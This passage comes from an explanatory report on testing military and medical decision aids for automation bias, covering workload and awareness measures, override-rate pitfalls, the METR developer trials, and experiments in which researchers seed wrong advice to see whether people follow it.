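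An operator who can predict when the aid will fail knows which cases to check more carefully. A tester can measure this ability by showing the operator each case before the advice appears and asking whether the aid will get it right. The tester can then calculate d′, counting a correctly predicted failure as a hit and a predicted failure that does not occur as a false alarm. A d′ near zero means the operator predicts the aid's failures about as well as chance.

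Operators also need to recover when the aid fails. The tester can insert a wrong label or switch the aid off mid-exercise, then time how long the operator takes to notice and how long to reach the right decision. If operators are slow to notice, the display may make failures hard to see. If they notice at once but are slow to reach the right decision, they probably need more practice without the aid.

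### Workload, awareness, trust and confidence

The most familiar workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation, in which people rated ten possible workload factors. Hart and Staveland kept six of them for the questionnaire. MeasuringU, a usability research company, puts the number of participants at 247.

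After a task, the operator rates each factor on a 20-unit scale. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of factors and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor is the operator's choice becomes its weight. An invented air-defence operator might answer like this:

| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 14 | 4 | 56 |
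| Physical demand | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Effort | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Frustration | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | | 15 | 192 |

The workload score is 192 / 15 = 12.8. A plain average of the six ratings would be 9.7, because it would give physical demand, which is low for a seated radar operator, as much weight as time pressure.

The performance rating is the operator's own opinion. A crew that forwards every label without checking it can truthfully report little effort, and can also report good performance if nobody has told it about its mistakes. Lower workload is therefore a benefit only if errors have not risen.

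Usability questionnaires have the same limit. *Development and Validation of the NASA Modified System Usability Scale (NMSUS)*, a NASA memo, defines usability as a user's ability to complete a task with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but describes the widely used System Usability Scale as a measure of perceived usability. NASA assesses usability alongside workload and errors during spacecraft tests. Astronauts repeatedly questioned whether the scale's statements seemed to measure the right thing, even though researchers had validated it well. Military crews might raise similar objections to a questionnaire written for office software.

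The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a freeze-and-ask test of what operators know. The tester stops a simulation at a moment the operators cannot predict, blanks their screens and asks what is there, what it means and what will happen next. For example, the tester may ask how many aircraft are within 50 kilometres, which one is a threat and which will reach the ship first. The tester then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

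When testing a decision aid with SAGAT, the tester needs to freeze the simulation while some seeded errors are on display and ask about the mislabelled aircraft. If the aid has labelled a friendly aircraft "hostile" and the operator answers "hostile", the operator has remembered the screen correctly but is wrong about the aircraft. When the label is correct, a correct answer could come from knowing what the aircraft is or from only remembering the label. SAGAT's drawbacks are that it interrupts the task, its questions may teach operators what to watch, and nobody can use it in a real battle.

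On trust questionnaires, operators rate how far they agree with statements about whether the aid is dependable. An average of 6 out of 7 could be appropriate for an aid that is right 99% of the time but alarming for one that is right 70% of the time. Researchers learn more by asking about trust under several conditions and comparing the answers with the aid's accuracy in each. For example, trust should be lower at dusk if the aid does badly then. Even so, an operator may report little trust and still accept every label because the alternative is too slow.

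Testers can also ask operators how sure they are of each decision and compare this with how often they are right. Suppose operators are 75% sure on average and right 75% of the time without an aid, but 95% sure and right 85% of the time with it. Accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points but confidence by 20, so a commander who relies on the crew's confidence will double-check too few of its decisions. Even when average confidence matches accuracy, it may not show which decisions need checking. An operator who claims to be 85% sure of every track, and is right on 85% of them, gives the commander no help in choosing which to check.

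### What logs can and cannot reveal

The simplest measure from the logs is the override rate, how often operators reject the aid's advice. In a hypothetical exercise, two crews each receive 1,000 labels of "friendly" or "hostile" and override 20 of them.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the aid | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong labels the crew overrides | 18 | 10 |
| Right labels the crew overrides | 2 | 10 |
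| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Errors that remain | 4 | 100 |

Crew A has a good aid and catches nearly all its mistakes. Crew B has a worse aid and catches one mistake in ten. Its overrides do no good at all, since they fix ten errors and create ten. The override rate is the same because it mixes three quantities:

override rate = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Here *q* is the share of labels that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong labels that the crew overrides, and *r* the share of right labels that it overrides. Crew A's overall override rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 2%. Crew B's is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.011, also about 2%. A log without ground truth shows only this overall rate. A tester who seeds errors knows which labels were made wrong and can estimate *c* directly from them, provided the seeded errors resemble the aid's real ones.

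Logs can also record which sources an operator opens before accepting advice. This helps show whether the operator could have avoided a commission error, for example by opening a radio intercept that contradicted the aid's label. But operators can open a document without reading it, and crews that know their commander counts clicks may open more documents without checking the advice more carefully. The measure also depends on the display, since operators have nothing to open if all the evidence is already on the screen.

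Comparing how long operators spend on right and wrong advice can show whether they treat the two differently. If they take four seconds over each, they are probably not noticing anything odd about the wrong labels. If they take four seconds over right advice and twelve over wrong advice, they may be noticing something odd, or the aid may be failing on hard tracks that would slow anyone down. A tester can separate these explanations by seeding wrong labels on easy tracks. Response times also need to be interpreted alongside the decisions, because an expert may reject an absurd label in one second, while a worried novice may stare at it for a minute and then accept it.

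*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers need to adapt traditional human-factors methods for deployed systems, which require ongoing monitoring. Logs suit this monitoring because they accumulate without interrupting the crew. A sudden drop in overrides after a software update would warrant a closer look, because it could mean that the aid has improved or that the crew has stopped checking it.

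### What the Pentagon asks testers to measure

The US manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, lists eight matters to evaluate under human-machine integration. The list includes no scale or pass mark, and only some of the eight can be scored as written.

| What the manual asks testers to evaluate | Ready to score? | What a tester has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks of the system and its human, and what might prevent success | No | A list of test cases, with a right answer for each |
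| Usability | No | A questionnaire, plus times and error counts |
| Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and amount of work handled | Yes, given ground truth | A decision on whether accuracy means the aid's or the team's |
| The user's ability to predict and interpret the system's actions | No | Predictions before each output, and questions with known answers |
| Confidence between user and system | No | Confidence or trust ratings to compare with accuracy |
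| The user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Partly | Seeded errors and a time limit |
| Instructions and resources for users | No | A test of people who have had only those instructions |
| Effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team | No | Error rates for the operator, the aid and both together |

The third item is the most concrete, but the term "workload" can mislead because it refers to how much work the system can handle. An aid that processes 1,000 tracks an hour would score well even if the operator could not keep up, so a tester also needs a measure of the operator's workload, such as NASA-TLX. Elsewhere, the manual calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could fill this gap.

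"Accuracy" is ambiguous. The glossary defines it for an AI-enabled system as the percentage of correct predictions that the *model* makes on a dataset, which measures the aid alone. But the list item refers to how often the whole system performs its tasks correctly, and the first item counts the human as part of the system. No item covers how well the same people could perform without the aid, so a tester could complete all eight and still not know whether the aid reduces errors. The manual excludes generative AI for now, which leaves out planning aids built on language models.

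The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2024), published separate test frameworks for AI models, human-systems integration (fitting a system to the people who use it), systems integration and operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which has a section on these frameworks, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas testers need to examine during development to avoid costly rework.

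Human-systems integration, trust and teaming need scales too. Human-systems integration is too broad for a single score, so a tester has to break it down into parts such as workload, awareness and usability. Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the aid's accuracy, so a tester can score calibration by comparing trust ratings, or preferably acceptance rates, with accuracy under different conditions. To score teaming, the tester can compare the error rates of the operator alone, the aid alone and the two together.

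### Whether satisfaction tracks performance

Testers could save a great deal of effort by asking operators how much an aid helps them, if operators could tell. Becker and colleagues' trial is a rare direct check of whether people can. They had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks from open-source software projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, AI could not change which tasks the researchers compared.

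When they could use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading tools between February and June 2025. They reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for, so the outcome was close to the time needed to reach a sound decision.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
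| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Comparison of tasks with and without AI | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 2% to 39% more time. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but the developers' own estimate is far outside that interval.

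The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made. One likely reason is that a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI. An operator judging whether an aid has prevented errors has the same problem.

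The measured times were also self-reported, but reporting how long a task took is easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other outcome measures.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues consider whether the developers traded speed for ease, but class the evidence as unclear. If the developers did make that trade, they had good reason to be satisfied even though they were wrong about their speed. A military aid could likewise lower a crew's NASA-TLX score while slowing the crew down.

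METR's later evidence points towards a speedup, though it is also consistent with no effect. In a second trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before needed 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR calls these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The missing people and tasks are likely the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its figures.

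*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People's expectations may therefore give some indication of which tasks an aid helps with, even if they are a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

Self-reports can also vary with the wording of the question. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the phrasing. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

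Estimates based on logs can also be too high. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from usage records that seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the benefit, since saving 90% of the time on the tasks people give to AI does not make them ten times as productive overall.

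For military testers, the 2025 trial is good evidence that even skilled, experienced people can misjudge whether an aid speeds them up or slows them down. It does not show that a military aid would slow crews down. The trial timed 16 developers on long tasks in familiar code, using tools that newer ones have since replaced, and did not measure errors. No enemy was trying to deceive the software, and the developers could ignore the AI whenever they liked.

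It is also unclear whether military operators would be better or worse judges of an aid than the developers were. Operators may repeat a ten-second task hundreds of times, which should make changes in speed easier to notice. But an air-defence operator may never learn what an aircraft really was, whereas a developer can run the code and hear from a reviewer. Operators' impressions of an aid's accuracy therefore deserve less weight than their impressions of its speed.

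METR's recruitment problem would take a different form in a military test. An exercise director can give every crew the same radar tracks, so nobody can hold back the ones that suit the aid, and a commander can order crews to work without it. But crews that have used an aid for a year may do worse without it than they used to, because they are out of practice or resent losing it. That would make the aid look better than it is. Measuring how crews perform unaided before the aid becomes routine avoids this.

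## Laboratory experiments in which the aid is deliberately wrong

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer to every case and decides what the aid will advise. Suppose operators classify 200 radar tracks, and the experimenter programs the aid to label 180 correctly, label 10 wrongly and give no label for the other 10. One group of operators sees the labels and a comparison group works without the aid. The difference between the groups' errors on the 180 correctly labeled tracks is roughly the number of errors the aid removes, and the difference on the other 20 is roughly the number it adds. Each difference is still a net figure, but correct labels seldom cause errors and wrong labels seldom prevent them, so this design comes closer to counting removed and added errors separately than a comparison of total errors does.

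The tracks given wrong labels may be harder than the others, so the comparison group has to classify the same ones. Better still, the experimenter can mislabel different tracks for different operators. The screen also has to show evidence against each wrong label, unless the purpose is to measure errors that nobody could have avoided. Experimenters usually tell operators beforehand that the aid is good but imperfect, without saying when it will fail.

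*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a careful experiment in which people chose plans for uncrewed vehicles with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Three quarters of the trials were identical in both conditions, so the researchers could compare how people treated the same advice when the aid's record differed. They classed a trial as unreliable whenever the aid's information was inaccurate, even if the plan it recommended was correct. Otherwise, people who accepted a correct plan because of inaccurate information would have been counted as judging the aid well.

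Many experiments lack a comparison group. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

### Omission and commission errors in a flight task

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) became the model for later experiments. It compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. For half of them, a message panel announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the panel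 failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong directions that the gauges and map contradicted, and students followed 65% of them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Skitka's averages are detailed enough to split the result by what the aid did. The unaided figure for the events where the aid gave wrong directions is the unaided total minus the other two unaided figures.

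| What the aid did | Events | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct directions | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Gave wrong directions | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| **All events** | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

The aid therefore removed at least 11 errors and added at least 6 per 100 events. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that unaided participants outperformed those with the aid, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed but not of the 100 events overall.

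The same figures can be used to roughly estimate how often the aid could fail before it stopped reducing total errors. It prevented about 0.13 errors for each event it handled correctly and added about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If students had reacted the same way however often it failed, the break-even failure rate would have been about 20% of events. They would probably have been more careful with an aid that failed that often, so the real break-even rate may be higher.

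Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports several explanations from Skitka and her colleagues for why students missed gauges that were in front of them: people take short cuts, make less effort when they share a task, and tend to treat a computer as an authority. Some of the questionnaire data fit the shared-effort explanation. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they neither found the task easier nor tracked the target better than the unaided group did.

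The participants also did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they believed it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Telling operators that an aid makes mistakes is apparently not enough to get them to check a particular message.

Alberdi (2009) argues that what looks like complacency may often result from more complex reasoning under uncertainty. For example, an image analyst might think there is an even chance that a blurred shape is a launcher. The software marks 95% of launchers and 5% of other shapes, and it has not marked this one. If its errors are independent of whatever makes the picture hard for the analyst, the missing mark lowers the chance of a launcher from 50% to 5%. The analyst can pay full attention, reason correctly and still miss a real launcher. A reminder to stay alert would not prevent this error, but a second sensor might.

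In a similar test in medicine, people prescribed drugs with computer alerts that were right, wrong or absent. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that wrong advice increased omission errors by 25% to 33%, depending on the task, compared with no computer support. Between 52% and 66% of participants acted on incorrect alerts. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Harder tasks and interruptions did not change the bias, which fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that the bias rises with mental load.

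### Wrong recommendations under time pressure

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, examined the question in a targeting task. Eighteen people had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. In some conditions the aid only organised the relevant information, and in others it recommended engagements. The researchers set the aid to be right either 60% or 80% of the time.

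People made decisions faster with reliable advice than without an aid. When the 80% reliable aid was wrong, they lost more accuracy with recommendations than with organised information. When the 60% reliable aid was wrong, both types of output reduced accuracy. One plausible explanation for the difference at 80% is that a hurried operator has no time to check a recommendation, because checking it means redoing the comparison the aid was supposed to save. An operator who gets only the distances and unit types has to make that comparison anyway and may notice when something does not fit.

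The sign to look for is therefore faster decisions when the advice is right, combined with less accurate decisions when it is wrong. A test that reports only average decision time and accuracy can hide both effects. The experiment had only 18 participants, so it is better evidence that the type of advice matters than of how much it matters.

Operators do not always accept wrong advice quickly. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, people used an aid that was right 80% of the time. They were less accurate and slower when the aid was wrong. They may have noticed a conflict but not resolved it in time.

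### Experts given false suggestions

Pilots and doctors have more knowledge than students to help them catch an aid's mistakes. But in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

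For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
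|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The whole gap between the columns can't be counted as added errors, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and there was no unaided baseline. The readers also didn't simply accept the suggestions. If these rates apply to the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of the mammograms, compared with the 70% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

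In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which falsely marked an aneurysm on some of them. On those scans, inexperienced readers correctly answered "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. The result is encouraging for experts, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on them.

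Experts may be more easily misled when the aid marks nothing. In a more recent experiment, ten mammography readers worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median detection rate for cancers the tool missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that on those cases the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These changes seem too small to explain the fall in detection, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

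The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect from the one found with aneurysms. On healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers were right 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. Practice may account for some of this improvement, since everyone did the unaided round first. The tool also displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of each kind of wrong output, since some kinds may not add errors.

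### Why a steady record produces more errors

Lyell and Coiera review the finding that an aid whose accuracy stays constant leads to more automation-bias errors than one whose accuracy varies. The best-known experiment behind this finding is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Participants flew a simple flight simulation and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. For others, it alternated between a high and a low share every ten minutes. Participants noticed about a third of the malfunctions that the constant system missed, compared with about four fifths of those that the varying system missed.

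The likely reason is that periods of poor performance reminded people to keep checking. The gap opened only after about 20 minutes, and it disappeared when people had nothing to do except monitor the engine. Lyell and Coiera found later evidence of automation bias in single tasks too, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify, so giving an operator only one job does not always prevent it.

A short test is a poor way to measure how reliably a crew catches an aid's errors. If a radar aid is wrong on 2% of tracks and a crew classifies 100 tracks in an afternoon, the crew has a 13% chance of encountering no errors. Even if the experimenter seeds ten errors and the crew catches them all, the crew might still miss up to about a quarter of such errors in the long run. A 15-minute test may also end before the crew has stopped checking the aid's output.

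Adding more seeded errors makes the estimate more precise but changes what the test measures, because a crew that sees the aid fail every few minutes will start to distrust it. To observe 100 failures, a tester could give one crew 200 tracks with 100 wrong labels, or give 50 crews 200 tracks each, with two wrong labels per crew. The second design costs far more, but only the second resembles working with an aid that is 99% accurate.

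The aid's first failure also needs its own score, because a crew that notices it has been warned that the aid can fail. To study this first failure, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to an aid that worked correctly, then compared the effect of wrong advice with that of missing advice (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, 2015).

### Anchoring on the first suggestion

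Operators can reject a wrong suggestion and still end up too close to it. This is anchoring, in which the first figure or answer people see pulls their judgment towards it. A staff officer who would have estimated 40 enemy vehicles might see the software's figure of 100, find it far too high and settle on 70. A log would record an override, although the aid had made the estimate worse.

To detect anchoring, a tester needs answers on a scale, not only a record of whether people accepted the aid's suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues measured how far readers' answers moved when the system suggested too serious a category. The average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In the aneurysm experiment, false marks also shifted inexperienced readers' ratings across the whole scale of suspicion.

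Changing whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement is a more direct test. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If an armed force had people answer first to prevent the aid from adding errors, the aid would probably also correct fewer of their mistakes, since people may cling to their first answer.

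### Errors that many operators share

Suppose ten air-defence crews watch the same friendly aircraft, and each crew working alone has a one in twenty chance of calling it hostile. If they err independently, an average of 0.5 crews will be wrong, and six or more will be wrong on about three aircraft in a million. Now suppose all ten use the same software. It wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in twenty as hostile, and each crew believes a wrong label 60% of the time but makes no other errors. The average number of crews that are wrong falls to 0.3, but six or more will now make the same mistake on about three aircraft in a hundred.

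The average error rate does not show whether operators were wrong on the same cases, so the tester has to record which operators were wrong on each case. Shared errors matter most where an armed force relies on a second opinion. The mammography figures give an idea of the size of the risk. If two readers each detect 71% of cancers independently, both will miss about 8% of them. With the aid, readers detected only 39% of the cancers that the tool missed. At that rate, both would miss about 37% of those cancers, and more if they tended to dismiss the same ones.

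In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs did the flight task with the aid. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Neither a prompt to verify each direction nor an instruction that students *must* verify made a difference. Training about the two types of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but had no effect on omission errors. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so a second person with nothing else to do might be more useful.

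Showing every participant the same errors also limits what an experiment can establish. When 27 radiologists each see the same 12 wrong suggestions, they make 324 decisions, but the experiment contains only 12 different mistakes by the aid. Recruiting another 27 radiologists would show more precisely how people respond to those 12 mistakes, but not how they respond to others. A tester therefore needs many different seeded errors as well as many operators.

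### Flawed advice from language models

Most older aids produced a label or an alert, whereas a language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a trial to measure how physicians respond to such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

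The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given unaltered ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval from 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Because the comparison group had good advice instead of no advice, only part of this loss is errors that the wrong advice added, and the rest is help that the physicians did not get.

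*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) includes unaided answers, because physicians made a diagnosis before seeing a model's answer and then its reasoning. After a biased answer from the model, their answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse. The odds ratio was 46, but its 95% interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. The odds ratio also combines unchanged answers with worse ones, and an unchanged answer is not an added error. Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The physicians rated the biased responses less favourably, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to correct it.

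The scoring method can also inflate the result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment with breast-imaging residents, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the model's wrong suggestion. This counts residents as biased even if they would have made the same mistake alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline, which is better evidence that the advice added errors.

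### Comparing the pair with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from a broader set of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39).

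People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combining them led to losses when the task was to choose between given options and gains when it was to create content such as text, though far fewer of the experiments involved creation. The gains might extend to software that helps staff officers draft plans, but planning an operation against an enemy is not much like writing a document with AI.

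On average, people did better with an aid than alone, which suggests that the aids removed more errors than they added. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) had reached a similar view of older medical aids in *Automation bias*. Those aids mostly improved performance but also introduced new errors that researchers often failed to recognise. People with an aid also did worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the aid was better alone, which shows that people did not manage to keep the aid's good advice while rejecting the bad.

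*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

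Other evidence is more favourable to the combination. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later randomised trial of GPT-4 in which physicians improved modestly on patient-care tasks, and work suggesting larger gains when users have had AI training or when the software fits into a collaborative way of working. So the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found may depend on how people and software work together. Training does not fully solve the problem, though, because the physicians given flawed advice by ChatGPT-4o had also received AI training.

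### Students and artificial error rates

These experiments may overstate the errors an aid would cause in military use, because bored students have little reason to check gauges and an armed force probably wouldn't field an aid that is wrong 30% of the time. Experience also seems to help people resist wrong advice. The most experienced readers were not misled by false aneurysm marks, although the sample was small, and they did much better than novices when mammogram suggestions were wrong. But pilots still shut down healthy engines, and mammography readers still missed cancers that they would probably have found alone. Soldiers have different training and different reasons to obey or doubt a machine, so only experiments on soldiers can show how far these results apply to them.

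The objection about error rates is right about the number of added errors but not about the chance that an operator will follow a wrong output. Roughly,

added errors per decision = share of wrong outputs × extra chance of error when the output is wrong

In the flight experiment, 6% of the aid's directions were wrong, and each wrong direction raised the chance of an error by about 65 percentage points. That adds about 390 errors per 10,000 events. If only 0.1% of directions were wrong and people reacted the same way, wrong directions would add 6.5 errors. People might become less careful with such a reliable aid, but even if they followed every wrong direction, they would make only ten added errors.

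*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, partly because 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong and the system was simulated. An artificial error rate can also make people more careful than they would be in the field, and the experiment then understates how often they would follow a wrong output there.

The mix of cases can also distort behaviour. Cancers are rare in screening but common in experiments, and readers who expect to find one may mark more mammograms as suspicious. To examine this, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and compared their assessments with the original ones from routine screening. Military testers could do the same with archived radar tracks, if the archive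 includes both the crews' original decisions and a reliable record of what each aircraft was.

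## Experiments on cadets and serving soldiers

Military training might make people better at judging an aid's advice, or it might make them more willing to act on it. Kahn and colleagues describe research on this question as limited. The few experiments discussed here also measured different things: whether cadets switched to wrong advice, whether soldiers approved a strike, and whether trainee officers fired at the right person.

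### Advice on friendly and enemy aircraft

The task Kahn and colleagues gave cadets comes from an earlier survey of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a suitable sample because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason civilians would do it differently.

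Participants learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practise on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback, then go through ten test rounds, the last five harder than the first five. In each test round, they have 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer "friendly" or "enemy". A message then gives them the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having had extensive testing and training or as still going through it. They see a reminder of their first answer and give a final one. In about one round in nine, they get no advice and their first answer stands.

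Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, whatever the message claimed about testing. In a choice between two answers, such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants did not know this, and anyone who believed the message had a good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they know. But a switching rate alone, like an override rate, can't show who relied too much on the advice.

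A more useful figure in their appendix shows what share of the answers people changed to match the advice corrected an error. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. At 50%, the advice adds as many errors as it removes. The rise suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to switch, although the figure leaves out everyone who kept their first answer.

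In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of extra credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough of the aircraft in them to check the advice.

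### One count of errors, several percentages

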